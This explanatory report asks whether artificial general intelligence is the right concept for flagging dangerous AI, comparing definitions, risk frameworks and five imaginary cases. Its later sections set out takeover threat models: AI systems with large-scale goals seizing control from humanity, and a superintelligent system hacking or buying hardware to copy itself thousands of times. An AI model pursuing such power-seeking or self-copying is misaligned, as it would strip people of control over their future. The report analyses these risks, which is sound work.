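# Is artificial general intelligence the right concept for identifying dangerous AI?

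## What a concept of dangerous AI is for

A concept of dangerous AI separates AI systems that could cause a catastrophe from those that could not. The best-known candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do. Many people who warn about AI treat the arrival of AGI as the point where the danger begins. However, *Defining dangerous AI* (2025), a paper in *AI and Ethics*, argues that the usual concept of AGI may be a poor fit for the systems that pose the greatest risks. The dispute is partly about terminology, but developers, governments and forecasters use these terms to make practical decisions.

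### Who needs the line

Developers need a threshold for deciding when a new model calls for extra precautions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each of which sets levels of ability at which tighter security and deployment controls apply. Governments have mostly relied on a cruder measure, the amount of computing used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic). A US executive order, since revoked, required reporting above 10²⁶.

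Forecasters use the line for a different purpose. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argued that GPT-3, a well-known language model of the time, was no significant threat to humanity because its understanding and generality were too low, and that a major threat might need the deep, cross-domain understanding that people have. Someone who accepts this will watch for general ability and estimate when it will arrive. If a much less general system could do the same damage, the warning will come too late.

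A bad definition can both miss dangerous systems and restrict harmless ones. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, considers definitions of AI as something that achieves goals in the world. These definitions include game-playing programs, which nobody needs to regulate, but exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because it does not achieve its goals. Measures of computing can fail too. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that an ability which takes 10²⁶ operations of training in one design may take only 10²⁴ in another that does more computing each time someone uses it. The second model would fall below both the European and the American thresholds.

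Restricting a harmless system is a less serious mistake than missing a dangerous one, because a government can lift a needless restriction but nobody can undo an extinction. This is a reason to use a broad concept of dangerous AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith deliberately includes some weaker systems that might not be very threatening, and he reminds readers to allow for this when they assign probabilities. But a concept that covers nearly every system doesn't help an inspector decide where to look first, and it holds back useful work in medicine or engineering without improving safety.

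### Catastrophes, agents and units

Writers differ widely on how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic. SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most advanced models, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines a catastrophe as something like several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order.

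An existential catastrophe is worse still. It means human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential or control over its future. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's shorter wording, "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". On the argument that the review examines, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it permanently lost power to AI systems, even if people lived on. A system could therefore be dangerous by the Californian standard without posing any existential risk. Most of the dispute about AGI concerns the existential standard, and "dangerous" has that meaning here unless otherwise stated.

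An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It need not be conscious or have intentions like a person's. In a multi-agent environment, the result of one agent's action depends on what other agents, human or artificial, do. In an auction, for example, whether a bid wins depends on the other bids. Some scholars regard such interactions as a separate route to existential catastrophe, and Chin describes the resulting risks as ones where nobody can trace the harm to a single agent.

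The unit of assessment is the thing that someone judges dangerous or safe. It may be a model, which is the product of a training run, or a running agent, which is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. It may also be a group of agents or a whole social arrangement in which AI plays a part. The choice affects what an assessor can see, because the same model might answer questions in a chat window or operate a company's servers overnight. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that autonomy is a property of the whole deployment, not a fixed attribute of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly includes systems as well as models in its definition of frontier AI.

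### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) analyses the dangers of AI using a framework from research on natural disasters. It keeps the usual technical definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, but splits each risk into three components. Hazard is the source of potential harm, such as a volcano's eruption and lava flows. Exposure is what the harm could reach, such as the people and buildings on the slopes. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard would affect them, which depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans. There is a risk only where all three are present, so even a large eruption poses no risk on an island with no people or property.

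The component that causes most concern differs between AI systems. For a program that diagnoses skin cancer, it is the hazard, because a wrong diagnosis can kill. For a recommender system, which picks the posts or products that a user sees, it is exposure, because the system reaches almost everyone on the most popular platforms, though it does little harm to any one person. For a social robot for small children or frail older people, it is the users' vulnerability, since the robot usually has few users and makes mostly harmless mistakes. The remedies also differ. Governments reduced a hazard when they banned asbestos, whereas closing a cracked bridge reduces exposure without repairing the crack.

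The split also shows that "dangerous AI" is ambiguous. The phrase can mean a system that is a serious hazard whatever its surroundings, or one that creates a high risk overall. Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *AI Systems of Concern*, use the first meaning. They look for characteristics that would make a system intrinsically dangerous, and they set aside systems that become hazardous only in risky surroundings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the surroundings more weight, because a system of limited ability may become highly consequential if it is very widely used or has a critical job. Both meanings are reasonable, and which is more useful depends on who is asking. A laboratory deciding whether to train a model knows little yet about who will use it or how well prepared they will be, while a regulator looking at a product with a hundred million users can examine all three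 components.

Any such assessment is harder for general-purpose systems. Zanotti and colleagues observe that nobody can list all the hazards of these systems in advance, because users keep finding purposes that the designers did not foresee. A developer can release a system to a small group first to limit exposure and gain some experience. But some harms may emerge only when a whole society uses the system, so a small trial that finds no harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

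### Misuse, accident and structure

Another common division is by the cause of the harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) start from two categories, misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI by a person, for example to fake a video for political disruption. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misunderstands the road. The term "accident" is broader than it sounds. As Chin notes, a model can fail at something people want or succeed at something they do not want, and a very able system that pursued its own goal against its makers' wishes would be an accident of the second kind. Many of the best-known warnings about AGI describe such a system.

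Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural causes, in which a technology changes people's incentives so that harm follows even though nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as intended, but on one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring on a war that few of them wanted. AI might have a comparable effect on nuclear deterrence. If it helped states find each other's hidden missiles and submarines, each side might fear losing the ability to strike back. In a crisis, that fear would create pressure to attack first, and the resulting war might involve no AI systems.

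One can recognise a structural cause by imagining that any single agent behaved differently and asking whether the risk would fall. It often would if the cause were a malicious user or a careless engineer, but it would stay about the same if the cause were structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example of an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set the snow moving.

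The categories overlap. The same article gives the example of the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, an accident with a structural cause. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post, also treats the categories as overlapping. They are more useful as questions to ask about a single harm than as a way to sort harms. Matteucci and colleagues associate accidents with the AI system, misuse with its operator, and structural harm with the interaction between the system and the world, whereas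 general intelligence is a property of the system only.

### Four tests for a concept

Any proposed concept of dangerous AI should pass four tests:

1. Inclusion: it covers the systems that could cause a catastrophe.
2. Exclusion: it leaves out the harmless ones.
3. Advance checking: someone can find out whether a system falls under it before any harm occurs.
4. Unit: it names the right unit of assessment.

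The first three adapt the requirements that Schuett sets for legal definitions. A law must not cover too little, which would make it ineffective, or too much, which would make it disproportionate. It must also be precise and practicable, so that people can easily tell from information they normally have whether a case falls under it. Schuett finds that the existing definitions of AI fail the most important of these requirements.

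Legal standards may seem too strict for a concept used mainly in research and public warnings. Matteucci and colleagues defend a looser standard, arguing that even a vague cluster of properties can guide policy while researchers work on better measurements. Schuett considers the related objection that courts handle imprecise words all the time, and replies that vagueness is a matter of degree and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it. Both points seem right. Vagueness counts against a concept but doesn't make it useless, and it matters more when the concept has to support a ban than when it guides a research programme.

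Advance checking tends to conflict with the tests of inclusion and exclusion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) considers when a quantity first becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and it learns the effects on society only after release. The quantities that can be measured earliest are also the least directly connected to harm. A concept could match the dangerous systems perfectly and still be useless if people could tell that a system fell under it only when it caused damage. Outside verification matters because companies have an interest in the result. The report cites experience with an earlier AI policy in New York as evidence that a rule may have little effect when a company alone decides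 whether the rule applies to it.

The unit test, which has no counterpart in Schuett's list, is included because a check can accurately measure the wrong object. Existing compute rules regulate the trained model, as Ansari points out, although much ability now comes from the software around a model and from computing at the time of use. California's SB 53 also looks at the model's contribution. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Carlsmith, by contrast, allows one "AI system" to consist of many smaller interacting systems. Inspectors who followed these different practices could examine the same data centre and report on different things.

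### Five cases

This report uses five imaginary cases to compare the rival concepts. People discussing AGI tend to assume that breadth of ability, planning, goals and influence arrive together, but each case includes some of these without the rest. The descriptions cover what the systems can do and how they behave, but mostly leave open who operates them and in what surroundings, because the rival concepts differ on how much that matters.

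Case A is a biological design model. Given a description of what a molecule or organism should do, it returns a better design than any human team could produce. It cannot plan, has no aims that last from one request to the next, and cannot help with anything outside biology. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a real system of similarly narrow scope.

Case B is an imitator. It matches skilled people at nearly everything, from contract law to plumbing advice, by predicting what a skilled person would do next and doing it. It never does anything else, no matter how useful another action might be.

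Case C is a strategist, an agent that is superhuman at strategy and persuasion. It can anticipate rivals' moves many steps ahead and talk most people into most things. It is poor at much else, and might be unable to steer a robot across a room or follow an undergraduate chemistry course.

Case D is a group of a thousand agents, each moderately able. They build on each other's partial results and divide up tasks that are too large for any one of them.

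Case E is an economy of AI services that each do a limited job and do what their owners ask. Matteucci and colleagues describe a somewhat similar proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, in which a highly automated research process produces a wide range of separate services with limited autonomy. Case E adds competition. Firms that let the services set prices, choose suppliers and hire staff do better than firms that leave those decisions to people, so the services make more of the decisions every year, even though no service disobeys and nobody chose to put them in charge.

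## What artificial general intelligence means

Artificial general intelligence has no agreed definition. The rough definition used so far leaves open how many cognitive tasks a system must perform, whether it is compared with an ordinary person or a world expert, and whether it must work without supervision. Writers settle these points differently, so a system may be AGI by one definition and far from it by another.

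*AGI*, a briefing by the AI evaluation organisation METR, quotes an early definition from Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a small group of researchers also used the term for their goal of building thinking machines, which most of their field then thought foolish. They expected machines to pass the human level eventually, and one of them, Ben Goertzel, calls that level "an arbitrary point".

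Much of the later confusion comes from treating generality and level as one quantity. Generality is the range of things a system can do, and level is how well it does them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, considers the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) general, though they were barely articulate. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Other researchers care more about how a system learns. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to learn from the entire internet, and *google just rewrote the rules for agi* reports that François Chollet judges intelligence by how quickly a system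 picks up new skills.

### Universal intelligence

The most abstract definition does not mention people at all. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treat intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, represented by the rule it uses to choose each action based on everything it has observed so far. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess against a fixed opponent, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with the total reward in each capped at 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

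K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. Each environment's reward is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), so simpler environments count more and each extra bit halves the weight. The sum of the weighted rewards is Υ, the agent's universal intelligence. If there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 10 bits, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that collected the full reward in the simpler environment and nothing in the other would score 0.125, while an agent with the opposite results would score about 0.001.

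This weighting gives little credit for some dangerous abilities. An environment that contains rival firms, armies or a suspicious public normally takes a very long program to describe, so success in any one such environment adds almost nothing to the total score. On this measure, the strategist of Case C could gain less from outwitting every government on Earth than from solving a few simple puzzles. Its talent would raise its score noticeably only if it also helped in simpler environments.

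The measure is also hard to use. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. A program's length also depends on the language it is written in, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the choice of language affects the ranking of agents so much that the measure is subjective. Finally, the formula ranks agents but has no threshold, so anyone using it to mark the arrival of AGI would have to choose one and defend it.

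### Work and money

Companies have preferred to define AGI by the work it can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The words "highly autonomous" exclude a system that needs a person to direct every step, however able it is. "Outperform" means that matching humans isn't enough, but the charter doesn't specify which humans. "Economically valuable work" means roughly what somebody would pay for, so the tasks that count change with the economy. Read literally, the phrase also includes nursing and bricklaying, which would rule out any system without a capable robot body.

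METR avoids that last problem by defining AGI, for its own use, as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on complicated projects lasting months. Google (2025) uses a less demanding definition, which is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. It doesn't mention autonomy or how long the tasks take.

The charter's definition came up publicly when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company thought the model probably marked the onset of AGI, according to *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept",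 in remarks that *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes from another outlet. The term once had legal force because an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft made AGI a contractual trigger, but that trigger was gone by the time of the release. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

Some definitions of AGI use economic results instead of abilities. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has suggested 10% economic growth as a benchmark. A related idea, transformative AI, means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Profit is easy to count, but it is poor evidence of general ability. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent.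 Profit and growth can also be measured only after a system has been in use for some time, so they would fail the test of advance checking even if they tracked danger well.

### Levels of performance

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), by a Google DeepMind team that included Legg, replaces the single threshold with a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, and the other has five levels of performance. An emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person. A competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an expert system the 90th and a virtuoso the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms everyone. The grid is stricter than it looks because it compares systems with skilled adults. A system at the 50th percentile for translating Portuguese is as good as the median translator, who is far better at it than the median person.

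The blog Zbigatron reproduces the team's 2023 examples. The team rated smart speakers such as Siri as competent narrow systems. It rated Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at chess and Go, as virtuoso narrow systems, and AlphaFold as a superhuman narrow system. Chatbots such as ChatGPT counted as emerging AGI, and no system had reached a higher level of generality.

The grid is better than a single line for judging danger because it does not force a protein model and a chatbot onto the same scale. However, one cell can hold very different systems. The team also classed Stockfish, a program that only plays chess, as superhuman narrow AI. Case A, which could design a new organism, would go in the same cell. The grid also does not show how independently a system acts, because Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale.

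### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a definition that people could measure. By their definition, an AGI has at least the range and depth of mental skills of a well-educated adult, and they test for it with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. The tasks follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up from more than a century of test results. It yields ten broad domains, each worth 10 points, and a system is AGI at 100%. The paper gives scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

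| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's abilities were uneven. It scored full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, and without outside help it could not learn a user's name one day and recall it the next. Both models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the totals are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging how close AGI is now.

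The scoring gives no extra credit for exceeding the level of a well-educated adult in any domain, which matters for judging danger. A model that knew more virology than any living scientist would get the same marks for it as one that had mastered ordinary school and university biology. The weights within each domain matter too. Planning, which the paper describes as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a goal, is worth 1 point of the 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. That may be reasonable in a survey of the human mind, but somebody worried about an AI system outmanoeuvring its operators would be unlikely to weigh the two equally.

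Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system's strengths mask a weakness. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a huge transcript of its past work before each step. They consider this inefficient and brittle, and they expect it to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. This is a good reason not to call such a model general. But if the workaround holds for as long as an attack takes, the model can do as much harm as one with lasting memory.

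### Two systems with the same score

A total score can also hide which abilities a system has. Suppose two systems, X and Y, each get full marks in six of the ten domains and nothing in the other four, so both score 60%. Both have reading and writing, working memory and memory retrieval, and neither can store new memories. X also has general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning about new problems, while Y has sight, hearing and speed instead.

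Suppose also that X's knowledge of biology goes far beyond what full marks require, and includes how to make a virus spread more easily. A person who wanted to start a pandemic could ask X for a plan and for help whenever an experiment failed. Y could describe photographs of the laboratory and transcribe what people said there, but it could not help with the science. Only X could contribute to mass harm, but an inspector who saw only two scores of 60% would have no reason to treat the systems differently. There are 210 ways to choose six domains out of ten, so 210 different systems could reach 60% with full marks in six domains and none in the other four, and more could reach it with partial marks.

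Changing the weights would not solve the problem, because in any total where several domains count, a gain in one can offset a loss in another. An inspector could separate X from Y by giving nearly all the weight to knowledge and reasoning, but the total would then no longer measure generality. The ambiguity shrinks near the top of the scale, because a system can reach 100% only with full marks in every domain. Even at 100%, the total does not show how far the system surpasses an educated adult in virology.

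Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total score is a convenience that could mislead. For example, a system could score 90% but have a kind of amnesia because it has no long-term memory storage. They recommend reporting the whole profile. The score was not meant to rate danger, and it would be a mistake to use it that way. They also define several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which can produce new pathogens, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can attack power grids and financial systems.

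### Legg's bar and Hassabis's

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, use different standards for AGI. Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can. Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, a summary of an interview with Legg, explains that he wants to avoid a standard that is too high or too low. A system does not qualify if it fails at something nearly everyone can do, but it need not be brilliant at anything. In that interview, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI within a decade.

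For Hassabis, AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala reports in *It's Soon* that in October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. A system that matched a typical accountant in every mental respect would be AGI by Legg's minimal standard but would fail the Einstein Test, as would the accountant and almost every physicist in history.

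Both forecasts give dates around 2028, but they concern different systems. Kanchwala makes a similar point about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose forecast also sounds close to Hassabis's but uses a different definition. Legg has also endorsed a stricter definition than his minimal one. In September 2026 he, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google president, launched a forum for essays on AGI. Their opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. The three expected the remaining gaps to close soon. Less than two weeks after Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to say anyone had achieved AGI.

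### Which of the five cases are AGI

The definitions also classify the five imaginary cases differently. The table leaves out universal intelligence, which has no threshold.

| | Charter | Levels of AGI | Score out of 100 | $100 billion profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: biological design model | No | Superhuman, but narrow | Close to 0 | Possible |
| B: imitator | Borderline, since it matches people without clearly outperforming them | Competent AGI or better | Close to 100 | Possible |
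| C: strategist | No | Superhuman, but narrow | Low | Possible |
| D: thousand agents | Unclear | Depends on whether the group counts as one system | Depends on whether the group counts as one system | Possible |
| E: economy of services | Unclear for the whole, no for each service | Each service is narrow | Low for each service | Possible for the whole |

Only the imitator is a good candidate for AGI under the definitions that measure ability. The group in Case D is harder to place because these definitions are meant for testing a single system, and general ability might first appear in a network where no member has it alone (some writers call this "patchwork AGI"). The profit column is nearly useless for telling the cases apart, and can even rank them in the opposite order from the score. The biological model might earn $100 billion from new medicines while scoring almost nothing, and the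 imitator might score close to 100 but earn very little if several rival firms sold the same service cheaply.

### Is the term too vague?

Some critics conclude that AGI is a poor basis for any serious judgement. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, argue that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus, because researchers appear to be working towards one goal when they are working towards several. They also argue that choosing a definition is never purely technical, because deciding which abilities count as intelligence involves judgements about what is valuable. OpenAI's definition supports this second argument, since it is based on paid work and so gives no credit for abilities that nobody pays for.

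Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan raise a different objection in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025). They expect AGI to have no moment comparable to the first nuclear test, which was unmistakable and immediately important. If AGI is defined by its abilities, reaching it will not by itself change the economy, because firms need years to reorganise around a new technology. If it is defined by its effects, people will recognise it only in retrospect. The point about slow adoption is less convincing for deliberate harm, since an attacker does not have to wait for an industry to reorganise. But developers who hope to recognise AGI in time to take extra precautions should take the rest of the argument seriously.

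Conflicting definitions of AGI cause the most trouble in risk assessment, because estimating a probability requires a definite event. Someone who agrees with Agüera y Arcas that AGI arrived years ago would put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 100%, while someone who insists on the Einstein Test would put it lower. The expected harm also depends on the definition, since a chatbot from 2023 and a machine that outdoes Einstein would not be equally dangerous. Two experts could therefore give the same probability of a catastrophe caused by AGI while disagreeing about nearly all the assumptions behind it.

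Defenders of the term can reply that vague words often have clear cases. Nobody knows how many grains of sand make a heap, but a truckload is one. A calculator is clearly not AGI, while almost anyone would call a system AGI if it outperformed every specialist in every field, learned new fields unaided and worked alone for months. A warning about such a system is definite, and disagreement over whether a current chatbot is AGI does not refute it.

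This reply defends many of the warnings, but it works less well for AGI than for heaps. People who disagree about what counts as a heap agree that the number of grains matters, while people who disagree about AGI may be using different measures, such as profits, test scores or speed of learning. Supervaluationism, one philosophical approach to vague words, accepts a statement only if it is true under every reasonable way of making the word precise. "AGI would be an existential danger" fails this test because, on Agüera y Arcas's reading, some AGI systems have been in use since 2023 without causing an existential catastrophe. The statement may still be true of systems above a high threshold, but then whoever makes it has to specify the threshold.

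The clear cases are also at the extremes, but developers and governments have to decide about the systems in between, such as Astra. Brockman thought Astra might be AGI, Legg thought any such announcement was premature, and Goertzel, who had been using it, told Musser that it lacked a creative spark. OpenAI did not need to settle whether Astra was AGI before restricting it. Fried reports that the company had already slowed the release for extra safety testing and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. It did this because Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety framework, meaning that it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

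## The argument that general intelligence is what makes AI dangerous

OpenAI restricted Astra because of a single ability, hacking, but many people who warn about AI still regard general intelligence as the more important line. Their main fear is that AI systems will take control of the world from humanity, and they doubt that a narrow system could do it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

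1. Humans control the planet because of their general intelligence.
2. An AI system with equally general intelligence could acquire any dangerous skill that it lacked.
3. Taking control from humanity, and keeping it, requires many abilities at once.
4. Therefore, the danger of an AI takeover begins with general intelligence.

The conclusion is only about takeover. It leaves open whether a narrow system could kill millions of people in some other way.

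Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) gives a careful version, which he calls the "second species" argument. People control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AI systems became better than people at those tasks and had goals that did not include obeying people, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo defends four claims: people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, these systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with human ones, and they will gain control of humanity's future. He thinks there is a significant chance of all this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. His argument therefore requires more than intelligence, and it would not apply to an intelligent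 system without large-scale goals.

### How humans came to control the planet

The intelligence of individual people does not explain human dominance. Ngo imagines a modern person sent back to the Stone Age, who would know far more than anyone else alive but probably couldn't take over the world. He attributes human power to large-scale coordination and new technology, both of which take many people. Luuk (2026) makes a similar point in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Archimedes was probably as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the measurements that led Einstein to the theory.

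The premise is partly right. General intelligence was probably necessary for human control of the planet, but that control also took thousands of years of shared work. Cooperation alone doesn't explain it, because other species, such as ants, cooperate in colonies of millions without developing physics. People can learn almost anything from each other, write it down and improve on it, and this kind of culture seems to depend on general intelligence.

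An AI system might not need those years. It could start with much of what people have already written, and it could be in many places at once. Ngo points out that his time traveller would have one body, no fast way to send messages and no infrastructure. Software does not have these limits. Running a trained system takes much less computing than training it, so its owner can run many copies, and a superintelligent system with internet access could buy or hack the hardware to copy itself thousands of times. Ngo thinks intuitions about a "single AGI" are out of date at that point. This reply makes the premise more convincing, but it makes the danger depend on how people deploy the system and whether the copies can work together.

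### Learning a missing skill

In the second premise, "general" must mean good at acquiring new abilities. A system can have a wide range of abilities without being good at this. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and that can also learn new skills and apply them in new fields. He notes that no human has this type of intelligence, though a large group of the best experts might have it collectively.

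A generally intelligent system that knew no virology could study the subject as a student does. If its developers removed a dangerous skill, it could learn the skill again, whereas a chess program with no knowledge of viruses will never acquire any. This is perhaps the best reason to watch for generality instead of checking a list of separate abilities.

However, reading is not enough to acquire some kinds of knowledge. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. Luuk argues that experiments limit how fast even a superintelligent system could invent new technology, and illustrates this with a simulation. An agent faces a pool of ideas, of which a fraction r would work, and tests them one at a time. With probability β it picks the best idea, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of picking an idea that works is:

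$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

Suppose that one idea in ten works. A superintelligent agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds on 91% of its tests and an ordinary agent with a β of 0.1 succeeds on 19%, so the superintelligent agent is about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as good ideas become rarer, but never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two β values. Intelligence also doesn't shorten each test. Even an agent that always chose the best idea took 902 units of time to finish in a simulated physical setting, where each test was slow, compared with 9.4 in a digital one.

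The limit of 9 follows from the values Luuk chose. Against a weaker agent with a β of 0.009, the limit would be 100, so the simulation cannot show how much faster a real superintelligence would be. It also leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone. But it illustrates why a general system might need laboratories and months of work to acquire some dangerous skills. The premise is more plausible for hacking, where a system can test its ideas at computer speed, and for any catastrophe that existing knowledge is enough to cause.

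### General but harmless

A system that could learn a dangerous skill might never do so. Case B, the imitator, resembles a system described in a comment on Karl von Wendt's *Where are the red lines for AI?* (2022). The commenter argues that such a system might pose no existential threat, because it does not search for the most effective way to achieve a goal. But the commenter also says the system might notice it was not human and begin to improve itself, and thinks there is no good evidence either way.

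The imitator's safety depends on whom it imitates and whom it works for. Skilled people include fraudsters and weapons designers, and a criminal with a million copies of a competent hacker could do enormous damage. An accurate imitation of someone who seeks power might also seek it. Still, Aguirre sees a case that general AI at the level of human experts could be manageable even if it were autonomous. Societies already more or less manage many very clever people with their own aims. Human-level generality therefore does not seem enough to create an existential danger, although nobody knows whether a system this capable could remain a pure imitator.

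### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre avoids relying on generality alone. He proposes reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and locates the most acute risks where three properties meet:

- **Autonomy** is independence of action.
- **Generality** is the breadth of what a system can do and how well it adapts.
- **Intelligence** is competence at cognitive tasks.

Autonomy, generality and capability can each occur without the others. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, a small language model is general but weak and passive, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable but narrow. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that only humans combined all three at a high level, and he thinks many people mean this combination when they talk about AGI.

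He bases a legal proposal on the concept. The developer of a system that was highly autonomous, general and capable would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if the developer was not at fault. In some cases, executives could be criminally liable. A developer could qualify for lighter treatment by showing that the system clearly lacked one of the three properties. Examples include a trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability, a self-driving car, and a highly capable general system that only answered questions. Companies would then have a financial reason to build safer designs.

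This concept handles the imitator better than generality alone, because a regulator can ask how independently it acts and how far its abilities exceed human ones. Case A, the biological design model, is harder for the concept to handle. The model lacks both autonomy and generality, so under Aguirre's main rule it should be among the easiest systems to exempt. But he concedes in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably face stricter regulation "even if narrow and passive". That exception is sensible, but it means the three properties do not cover every system he considers dangerous.

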